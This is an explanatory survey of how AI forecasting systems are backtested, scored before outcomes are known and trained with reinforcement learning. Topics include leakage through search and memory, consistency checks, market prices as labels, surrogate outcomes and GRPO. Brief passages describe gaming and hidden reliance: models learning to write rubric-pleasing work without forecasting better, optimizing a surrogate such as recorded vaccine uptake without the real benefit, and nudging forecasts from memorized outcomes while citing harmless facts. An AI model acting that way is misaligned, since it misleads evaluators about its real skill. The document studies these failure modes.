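Adding the content filter lowered each model's score by 13 to 16 points. In the main benchmark, all 27 model configurations fell within 11 points of each other, so the choice of filter can matter more than the choice of model. Not all of the drop reflects leakage, because the filter kept only about 40% of the results and also discarded legitimate material such as schedules and speculation about the future.

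The filter also missed some leaks. An audit found later facts in 1.37% of 10,000 results that had passed the filter. If leaks are spread evenly, a system that reads 20 such results has about a 24% chance of encountering at least one leak.

A filter should not be given the answer, or it may remove good predictions. According to the FABench paper, this happened in a backtest called Agentic Time Machine, whose filter withheld a correct forecast of award nominations that had been published two days before the announcement. A filter that isn't given the answer can still make the test too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that it will remove a misleading article that has since been corrected, although a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with the misleading version.

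Searching only copies of pages saved before the forecast date is more reliable. FABench has an archive of about 20.1 million news pages that a web crawler captured before July 2026, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar archive of 18.8 million articles, but it dates each article by the publication or modification date in its metadata and uses the capture date only as a fallback. If the metadata gave only the publication date, an article published on March 3, updated on March 10 and captured on March 12 could appear in a test dated March 5 with the update included.

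FABench also lets systems search the live web through a content filter. If the filter missed many leaks, systems using the web should do much better than systems using only the archive. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.6 with the archive and 58.3 with the filtered web on the Brier index, where always answering 0.5 scores 50. The other seven models also did slightly better with the web. These small gains suggest that few leaks got through, although differences in coverage between the archive and the web could hide some.

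Old pages can still leak information through a search engine's ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. When results for "Yamal" were restricted to early 2022, the top five included a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, a 14-year-old footballer who only became famous later.

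This leak affects some otherwise careful tests. The company FutureSearch runs a backtest called Bench to the Future, which gives each question tens of thousands of pages saved before the question resolved, but the second edition used live Google results to order those pages. FABench ranks its archive by matching words, using statistics only from earlier documents. This prevents the leak, but the simpler search may miss relevant pages.

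### Checking what the model already knows

Freezing the documents doesn't affect what the model learned in training, and published training cutoffs are only a rough guide to what that includes. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 answered that its cutoff was October 2023 and that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to November 15. The date may have been a guess, since newspaper articles from October already discussed a November visit.

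*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 Metaculus questions and found that telling a model to ignore what it knows isn't enough to keep the answer from leaking in.

A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, provided the developer doesn't update the model or add recent facts to its standing instructions. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. (Training on past questions creates a further risk of leakage between the training examples.)

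FABench relies on stated cutoffs because most of the models it tests came out after July 1, 2026. It argues that none appears to know the outcomes, since the best scored only 55 without documents. That score rules out wholesale memorization, but weaker recall could still have helped.

### Asking and scoring

When asking for forecasts, the tester has to turn off any search tool built into the model. The backtest in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also blocks prediction-market pages, which may show how a question resolved.

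The outcome may become public before the official resolution date. In the OracleProto set, a report on a race in Monaco appeared on the last day of evidence that systems were allowed to use. Forecast-Dojo leaves at least two days between the last forecast and the recorded close of a market. This gap prevents a leak when a result is reported a day early, but not when news organizations call an election a week before the market closes.

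Choosing which questions to score can also bias the result. Forecast-Dojo excludes events if the market had already given the actual outcome a probability near 100%, but the rule doesn't exclude events if the market had given a wrong outcome a probability that high. This probably makes the market look less accurate than it was. The market still had a better Brier score than all 12 models tested, so its lead over them seems real despite this bias.

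### Tracing leaked claims with TimeSPEC

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the reasons a model gives for its forecast. They use a language model to split those reasons into factual claims, then use rules and web searches to determine when each claim first became public. A claim counts as leaked if it became public after the forecast date.

The method also estimates how much each claim influenced the forecast, by having the model forecast again from many different subsets of the claims. A claim's *Shapley value* $\phi_i$ is the average change in the prediction's score when that claim is added. If $\ell_i$ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise, the leaked share of the reasoning is

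$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

One test question asked whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with September 1, 2018 as the forecast date. The model Qwen3.5-35B made seven claims. Three described events in August, so they were allowed. Three mentioned a settlement with the US securities regulator. The model dated the settlement to late August, but it came on September 29. The last claim gave the size of the fine. The leaked share was 46%.

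TimeSPEC uses this kind of check to reduce leakage in its forecasts. It drafts a forecast from a date-filtered search, removes leaked claims and searches again for replacements. The model then makes its final forecast from the question and the claims that passed the check.

Zhang and colleagues tested TimeSPEC on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' training cutoffs:

| Model | Leaked share, date filter only | Leaked share, TimeSPEC | Brier, date filter only | Brier, TimeSPEC |
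|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.158 | 0.161 |

Another 827 questions resolved after the training cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. With only a date filter, the leaked share was still 17–19%, almost all of which must have come from search results. TimeSPEC reduced it to 3–4%.

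The method's main limitation is that it can detect only what the model writes down. A model that has memorized an outcome could shift its forecast toward that outcome while citing only harmless facts. TimeSPEC's final step uses the same model, with the same memory.

In one example, Qwen3.5-35B had to rank five health-care stocks by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019, without using knowledge of COVID-19. It ranked them perfectly, partly by citing Moderna's vaccine. After a simpler version of the check removed the most obvious leaks, the model swapped only two stocks. Two subtler leaked claims remained, so we can't tell whether those claims or unstated memory explain the result.

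### Measuring leakage and adjusting the score

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, estimate how much a model's memory improved its average score. The usual check is whether the model does better on questions that resolved before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorized these outcomes, yet the check found apparent leaks in four of the five, of up to 0.061 in Brier score. This is probably because a model's training data legitimately provides more information about the period just after it ends than about later periods.

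They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this legitimate knowledge from leakage. The tester needs an outside reference, and they propose two.

- **The cutoff date.** Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff. A sudden worsening of the score at that date is a sign of leakage.
- **A clean model.** A second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes shows how much scores would change without leakage.

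To illustrate the second method, suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.17 on later ones, while the clean model's scores on the same questions are 0.16 and 0.18. The tested model's score worsened by 0.05 and the clean model's by 0.02, so the difference of 0.03 counts as leakage. The tested model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.03, or 0.15. This assumes that without leakage both models' scores would have worsened by the same amount.

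Even a faint memory can improve a score a good deal. If leakage moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome, the remaining error is $1-w$ times the original, and the Brier score is

$$(1-w)^2\,b_0,$$

where $b_0$ is the score without leakage. Moving halfway therefore removes three quarters of the Brier score. On the Brier index, moving every forecast just a tenth of the way would raise a system from 50 to 55, the best score on FABench without documents.

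To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that the first copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the second's had those outcomes removed. On questions with no such documents, the copies did equally well. One document about a question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

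The cutoff method detected the planted leak but overstated it, estimating 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy also leaned toward "no" on later questions, which lowered its score there. A jump at the cutoff is therefore good evidence of leakage, but a tester shouldn't simply subtract it from the model's overall score.

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among leading models. They compared GPT-5.5's backtest with forecasts that two other models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's relative advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This drop is suspicious but not conclusive, because only 60 questions came from before the cutoff and a comparison with different models gave a drop of 0.034 that could be due to chance.

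The tests found no leakage in the other models, but they may have missed some. They could reliably detect only leaks of roughly 0.05 or more, which is larger than many of the differences between top forecasters. They would also miss leakage that affected both sides of the tested date equally. The method covers only what a model remembers, so it can't detect leaks through search.

### Frozen collections, buffers and live tests

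| Approach | Speed | Cost | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen document collection | Immediate once built | High at first, then low | Good for search, but the model may remember the outcome |
| Buffer after the training cutoff | A wait of some months | Low, but it rules out many questions | Good for memory if the cutoff is right, but search can still leak |
| Live test | Weeks to years | New questions and resolutions every round | Best, because nobody knows the outcomes |

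The first two work best together. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 330 questions that resolved between January 1 and March 28, 2026, after the tested models' cutoffs, and releases stored news articles to the systems day by day. Later models' training data may contain the answers, so someone has to keep writing new questions. FutureSearch evaluated systems on 2,386 questions in summer 2026, which shows this can work at scale.

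Buffers are becoming less practical as developers release models sooner after the end of training. Suppose a model's training data ends on June 1, and a tester who leaves a three-month buffer after that date starts on October 1. The test can use only outcomes from September, so it is a weak test of long-range forecasts.

The great advantage of a backtest is that repeating it is cheap. One pass through the 300 OracleProto questions cost $0.49 with GPT-OSS 120B and $64.74 with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer can compare dozens of versions this way, then enter the best one in a live test before making any public claim about its skill. (Simulated worlds can also prevent leakage, since their events aren't in any training data.)

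### Checklist for reading a backtest result

- Check who chose the questions and whether they could see the outcomes.
- Check that every possible answer could have resolved by the time of the test.
- If the system searched the live web with only a date filter, don't trust the score.
- If it searched saved pages, check how the tester dated and ranked them.
- Compare the forecast dates with the model's release date as well as its stated cutoff.
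- Look for the same model's score without documents, and for a market price or human forecast from the same date.
- Treat a lead of less than about 0.05 in Brier score as provisional until a live test confirms it, because current methods can miss a leak of that size.

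## Getting a signal before the outcome is known

A backtest can quickly score forecasts on past questions, but not a forecast made today about 2030. An evaluator who doesn't want to wait until then needs something measurable now that correlates with the eventual score. There are several candidates, most of them less noisy than outcomes, but all can look good when the forecast is bad.

### Consistency checks

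An evaluator can spot forecasts that contradict each other before the outcome is known. Suppose a system gives a 0.7 chance that the 2025 measles count will reach 2,000 and, when asked separately, a 0.4 chance that it won't. The two probabilities add up to 1.1, so at least one is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test ten rules of this kind. To measure how badly a system breaks a rule, they work out how much someone could improve its log score without knowing anything about the subject. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities $a$ and $b$, the guaranteed improvement is

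$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

Replacing forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.652 and 0.348 improves the total log score on the two questions by 0.011, whether or not the count reaches 2,000. Forecasts fail the check if this guaranteed improvement is 0.01 or more. The same error in the sum leads to a larger improvement when the forecasts are near 0 or 1. For example, the pairs 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.89 and 0.01, both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.10, but the guaranteed improvement is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

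They then compared these violations with the Brier scores of forecasters built on eight language models. Some questions came from forecasting platforms, and others were generated from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with more violations also had worse Brier scores.

| Rule | What must hold | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
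| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for two wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule did much better than the others. In the measles example, a forecaster who gives 0.7 to reaching 2,000 cases, and 0.4 to reaching 2,100 if the count gets to 2,000, must give 0.28 (0.7 × 0.4) to reaching 2,100. Negation, the most obvious rule, gave a signal in the wrong direction on the news questions.

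The combined figures are less impressive than they look. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so much of the signal may reflect better models doing better on both measures. There were also few forecasters. With a dozen, for instance, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.88.

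A more recent study found a closer relationship. It uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes as a general test for AI systems. The theorem says that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it fits some probability distribution, if and only if no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book. The largest guaranteed profit is a single measure of all the contradictions in the set.

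In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about next-day stock returns. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Buying a third of a unit of each separate range and selling a third of a unit of the combined one yields a sure profit of 0.011. Across the models, the rank correlation between this profit and the Brier score was 0.91.

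The profit also separated the models far more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. The coherence result came from only 100 combinations of stock and date. But all the questions were about stock returns, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

The same method works at any horizon. When Andrews and Sarkar asked one model about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, they could measure its incoherence immediately. We don't yet know whether incoherence predicts accuracy at ten years, because the outcomes haven't arrived. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which should eventually provide a test at about four years.

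### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, which may partly explain why that check is more informative. Using many checks makes it harder to pass by accident, but no set of checks can catch a forecaster that is coherent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

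Coherence is also easy to change without changing what the forecaster knows. Andrews and Sarkar's main model became almost perfectly coherent when they asked for all 14 probabilities in one prompt, and less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. There may be little left to measure on the simpler checks, since Yang and colleagues found that most of their models already did very well on two of them.

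The checks can also be faulty. "Launches by December 31" and "doesn't launch this year" aren't exact opposites if the deadlines are in different time zones. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to screen sets of related questions for such mistakes. A manual check of 150 of the approved sets found no errors.

Inconsistent forecasts tend to be less accurate, so correcting the inconsistencies might improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on GPT-5.1's forecasts, which had a Brier score of 0.152.

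| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning behind related forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model that reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every violation but made the forecasts worse. Taking the nearest consistent set helped only slightly, because Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each set, and a change that improves the set as a whole can make that one forecast worse. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. The nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the new pair is more accurate overall, but the first forecast,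 which was right, is now wrong.

Information about which forecast to trust helped most. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Paleka and colleagues similarly found that forcing a model to obey one rule didn't reliably make it more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

Accuracy can also improve while some contradictions get worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on final outcomes. The model's forecasts became more accurate and its violations fell 15% overall, but its negation violations rose 46%. It seems best to treat a violation as proof of an error somewhere, but a clean result as only weak evidence of skill.

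### Later forecasts and prices as provisional labels

Another approach is to score a forecast against a better-informed forecast made later. For example, a forecast made in December might predict whether a rocket launch in March will succeed. By February the engineers may have run a test, and the prediction market price will reflect the result. That price can serve as a provisional label until the outcome is known.

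Lee and colleagues argue that such a label can sometimes be better than the outcome. Suppose the test succeeds half the time, and the launch succeeds 90% of the time after a good test and 30% of the time after a bad one. The right forecast in December, before the test, is 0.6. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so it is a very noisy label for that forecast. A correct price in February, after the test, is either 0.9 or 0.3, which is closer to 0.6 and still averages 0.6. A correct December price would be exactly 0.6.

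Prices aren't always correct, and averaging more of them doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose the December price is always 0.05 too high and the February price 0.02 too high. The table shows the expected squared error from estimating the true value of 0.6 by averaging each label over a number of similar launches.

| Similar launches | December price | February price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
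| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0094 | 0.0240 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

With these numbers, the December price is best for up to about 43 launches, the February price from there to 375, and the outcome beyond that. Simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same pattern. Early prices do best when there are few similar events, later prices can do best when there are somewhat more, and outcomes do best when there are many.

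Reducing noise helps evaluation as well as training. Suppose one forecaster says 0.6 in December and another says 0.5. By the method used earlier for sample sizes, an evaluator needs about 750 independent launches to tell them apart using outcomes. Using February prices, if they are right on average, reduces that to about 280 and gives the answer a month sooner.

Some direct evidence supports training on prices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from the prices of heavily traded markets than from final resolutions. The latest price is also a strong forecast. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), it predicted resolutions better than every model trained on the markets' trading histories, by both the log and Brier scores.

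Early prices are less reliable. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten language models with prices at five points during 150 Kalshi markets, without showing the models the prices. Just after the markets opened, four models had better (lower) Brier scores than the market. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a score 17% lower than the market's. By the halfway point, no model beat the market, and just before the close Claude's score was 83% higher than the market's. The study gives no confidence intervals, and newer models might beat the market for longer. Still, it suggests that an early price can be less accurate than the forecast it is supposed to correct.

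Trading volume also matters because a price may be out of date if nobody has traded for a week, so Ye and colleagues keep only markets that traded actively on most days. Prices also reflect errors in how markets are resolved, as in the Strategy dispute.

A model trained only to match prices will struggle to beat the market. Lee and colleagues describe a compromise from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues. If the price was 60% and the event happened, the developer accepts any forecast between 60% and 75%. The outcome determines whether the forecast should move up or down from the price, and the price limits how far it can move.

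Most questions have no market. For these, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later forecast, made with more recent information. This could even work for questions too vague to resolve, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. But the model may make the same mistake on both dates. If it consistently underestimates how fast measles spreads, its November forecast will partly confirm its October one, and training will reinforce the error.

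### Revisiting the same question

The change between two forecasts can also show what the earlier one missed. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a system called Milkyway around this idea in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*. It forecasts the same open question on several dates. After each attempt, it records its prediction, reasons, sources and remaining uncertainties in a fixed-format note.

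A separate step compares the notes and looks for lessons, such as a source that the system should have checked earlier. It then makes small edits to a list of instructions for the next attempt, without changing the underlying model. The list covers which factors to track, how to find and check evidence, and when to stay uncertain, but it can't contain predicted answers or facts about the case.

One question was about a figure for migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct answer was 4.48. Four days before the question resolved, Milkyway predicted 35.2 because it had found a statistic that measured something else. It then wrote itself an instruction to stay uncertain until it found the right measure, and later another that pointed to the right page. Its next three predictions were 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24. Without the instructions, the same system still predicted 27.18 on the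 last day.

Wei and colleagues report that Milkyway scored 69.05 on 216 questions from the FutureWorld benchmark, against 66.27 for the best competing system. But the systems differed in several ways. A more careful test used the same model, tools and questions, and varied only what the system remembered between visits. The table shows how many points each version gained between four days and one day before resolution.

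| Model and date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Milkyway's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, May 5 | 35 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, May 6 | 28 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, May 6 | 28 | 3.7 | – | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, May 6 | 28 | 4.5 | – | 15.5 |

The instructions added 9 to 13 points beyond what the system gained from forecasting again with fresher news. This is encouraging because the versions' results diverged only once the instructions could take effect. But the samples are tiny, three of the four rows come from the same day's questions, and the forecast horizon was four days. In the Hebei case, the system learned where to look up a number, which is useful but may not help much with a question about 2030.

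Revisiting forecasts can also make a system too cautious if it treats every change as a mistake. A good forecast of 0.7 may fall to 0.4 after bad news, and the event may still happen. Over many questions, though, changes should average out to about zero. If a system's forecasts average 0.40 in January and 0.50 on the same questions in March, and a similar rise appears across many unrelated subjects, one set of forecasts is probably biased.

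### Grading the work

A developer can also reward the steps that lead to a forecast. A second model grades the work against a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as whether the system looked for a base rate or checked the resolution rules. UniPat AI uses rubric-based rewards in Echo, its forecasting system. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) applies rubric rewards to each segment of the work separately. The grading model receives only that segment and the summary of beliefs the system brought into it.

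This gives the developer many grades per question without waiting for the outcome, and it can reward a sensible search even if the forecast turns out badly. But the grader has to be able to recognize good forecasting. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, readers' ratings of written rationales tracked length much more closely than accuracy. A model trained on a rubric may likewise learn to write work that scores well without forecasting better. To guard against this, a developer can grade old forecasts whose outcomes are known and drop any criterion that doesn't correlate with better Brier scores.

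### Surrogate outcomes

Medicine and economics have dealt with slow outcomes for much longer than AI research has, and they usually use *surrogate outcomes*, which are early measurements that stand in for later ones. For example, tumor shrinkage may stand in for survival, or vaccine uptake for the number of measles cases a campaign prevents. Surrogates are especially relevant to plans, which often produce measurable changes long before their final results.

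Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one estimate. Let $S$ be the early measurements and $Y$ the long-term outcome. The researcher uses older data, in which both are known, to calculate the index

$$h(s) = E[Y \mid S = s],$$

the average long-term outcome among people with early measurements $s$. In a new experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average index in the control group.

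Suppose older records show that people who have a job 18 months after applying for help go on to work 60% of the time over nine years, and those without one work 30% of the time. In a new experiment, 50% of those who receive training have a job at 18 months, compared with 40% of those who don't. The index averages 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45% for the trained group and 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42% for the others. After 18 months, the researcher can therefore estimate that training increases the share of time spent in work over nine years by 3 percentage points.

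The estimate is right only if three assumptions hold:

- The experiment compares like with like, which random assignment ensures on average.
- The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements.
- Early measurements predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the new experiment as in the older data.

The assumption about how the treatment works is usually the hardest to defend. Suppose the training pushes people into jobs that don't last, so that trained people with a job at 18 months work only 50% of the time over nine years. The trained group's true average is then 40%, and the program does harm even though the index showed a benefit.

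Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California. Researchers could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of employment data, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited the full nine years. The errors are smaller because the index leaves out the luck that comes after the early measurements.

Surrogates can fail disastrously, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed. Because patients with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress these heartbeats. The trial enrolled only patients for whom a drug had already done this in a preliminary test, so the surrogate had improved for everyone. It then randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or take a placebo.

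Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the deaths in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The irregular heartbeats did predict death in untreated patients, but the drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms, which the surrogate didn't capture. An index built from earlier patients' records would have predicted that the drugs saved lives.

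A good correlation in past data is therefore not enough. Better evidence comes from earlier treatments of the same kind for which researchers measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, so they can check whether treatments that improved one also improved the other. An AI system that optimizes a plan for a surrogate makes this problem worse, since it may find ways to raise recorded vaccine uptake without preventing any measles.

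### From short horizons to long ones

The most common substitute for a long-range test is a short-range one. If a system forecasts well over three months, people tend to trust its ten-year forecasts too. This assumes that forecasters rank roughly the same at longer horizons, even though everyone's accuracy falls.

Over short spans, it seems plausible that models that do better on questions that resolve early will also do better on later ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* divided its 302 test questions by month of resolution, from May to August 2025. Accuracy fell gradually over those months, but the trained models had better Brier scores than the untrained ones throughout. In the measles forecasts that Merrill and colleagues studied, however, the more capable models did better at two weeks but worse at twenty.

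The evidence on human forecasters is thin because few studies have run long enough. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about the next few years and the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute published the near-term results in 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on the near-term questions did not correlate meaningfully with how much long-term risk a participant forecast.

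This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, since the long-range outcomes aren't known. It does mean that the near-term scores couldn't settle the disagreement about long-term risk. (Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' judgments, is another way to get a score in such cases.)

Results on individual subjects may be more useful than the overall average. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI system reached that level in July 2025. This is a small reason to give the experts somewhat more weight on the pace of AI progress. It is small because the outcomes of the tournament's AI questions largely shared a single cause.

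In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored a rare set of old forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast range grew on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

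A short-range test may show which subjects are worth forecasting at long range, even if it can't show which forecasters will be right. The study chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and its results may not carry over to subjects that change quickly, like AI. An evaluator deciding whether to trust a system's two-year forecasts could first compare it with other systems on the same kind of question at one week, one month and six months. If the ranking already changes between one month and six, the short-range results are a poor guide to accuracy at two years.

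## Training on outcomes that arrive late

A developer can use a forecast's score to improve the model as well as to judge it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, the program can often score an attempt within seconds, but to score a forecast, the developer has to wait for the outcome or use an event that has already happened.

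### One question in the training loop

Most of the experiments in this section use some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question:

1. The model forecasts the question several times. Its wording is partly random, so each attempt can reason differently and end at a different probability.
2. The system stores every attempt in full, including any searches.
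3. The developer waits for the outcome, or uses a question that has already resolved, as in a backtest.
4. A program scores each forecast with a proper scoring rule.
5. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*.
6. An update makes the text of attempts with positive advantages more likely, and the text of attempts with negative advantages less likely.

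Suppose the model's four forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04. Their average is −0.30, so the forecast of 0.8 gets an advantage of −0.04 − (−0.30) = +0.26.

| Forecast | Advantage after a yes | Advantage after a no | Average if the true chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
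| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

The right forecast, 0.6, never gets the largest advantage on a single question, because 0.8 scores better when the answer is yes and 0.2 scores better when it is no. But 0.6 has the highest average advantage over many such questions, so training on noisy outcomes still moves the model toward it on average.

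Training pushes the model only weakly toward the better forecast. The forecast of 0.6 scores better than 0.8 by 0.04 on average, but it scores 0.12 worse whenever the answer is yes and 0.28 better whenever it is no. By the earlier formula for sample sizes, telling the two apart reliably takes about 190 independent questions. By contrast, a model learning arithmetic gets the highest reward the first time it finds the right answer.

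### Irreducible chance

Amit Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters. Levy trained a small model in three ways on school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version rewarded answers for being close to the right one. The second randomly replaced each right answer with 100 or 0, so that 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. The third rewarded only the correct format.

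After 512 problems, the model trained on real answers reached about 75% accuracy, and the model rewarded only for format reached about 67.5%. The coin-flip version averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. At this scale, the noisy answers were no more useful than no answers.

But 512 problems is very few. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance of a yes. A very simple model trained only on the outcomes still reached a calibration error of 0.002, but that took about 500 outcomes per category. Real events seldom repeat that often, and Lee and colleagues point out that US presidential elections happen only once every four years. A forecasting model therefore has to learn methods that work across many kinds of events, such as looking for a base rate.

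Levy's models trained on real events initially failed to do this. When Levy rewarded them for final outcomes, they ended up answering 50% to everything, so Levy switched to market prices as labels. In a note from October 2026, Levy says that a known flaw in standard GRPO, explained below, weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. The flaw usually pushes forecasts toward 0 or 1, so it may not explain the 50% answers.

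In a later post, *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, Levy describes returning to training on real outcomes. With better search tools and a larger model, training produced much bigger gains than in the thesis. Training on market prices had brought fast gains on heavily traded questions but generalized poorly to others. Levy suspects the model had learned to find other people's forecasts online. The thesis's evidence for preferring prices to outcomes therefore looks weaker.

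The post also argues that this kind of noise is a solved problem. In ordinary training, a language model predicts the next word and is shown only one of the words that could have followed, yet the errors average out, especially if the developer makes the updates smaller over time. The comparison is fair, but language models learn from trillions of words, while the largest forecasting experiment described here used about 110,000 questions.

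Noise also makes it hard to reward good reasoning. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Its reasoning included how Trump might act "if elected 2024". The model gave a probability of 0.20 and the meeting didn't happen, so the forecast got a very good Brier score of 0.04 despite the confusion about the date.

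Correct forecasts based on flawed reasoning may be common. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, which trains on a rubric instead of outcomes, examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

### What training on past questions has achieved

Developers mostly train forecasting models on past events that happened after the model's training data ends. They rarely wait for new events because even a useful first signal would take weeks, according to *OpenForecaster*, a post about an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model.

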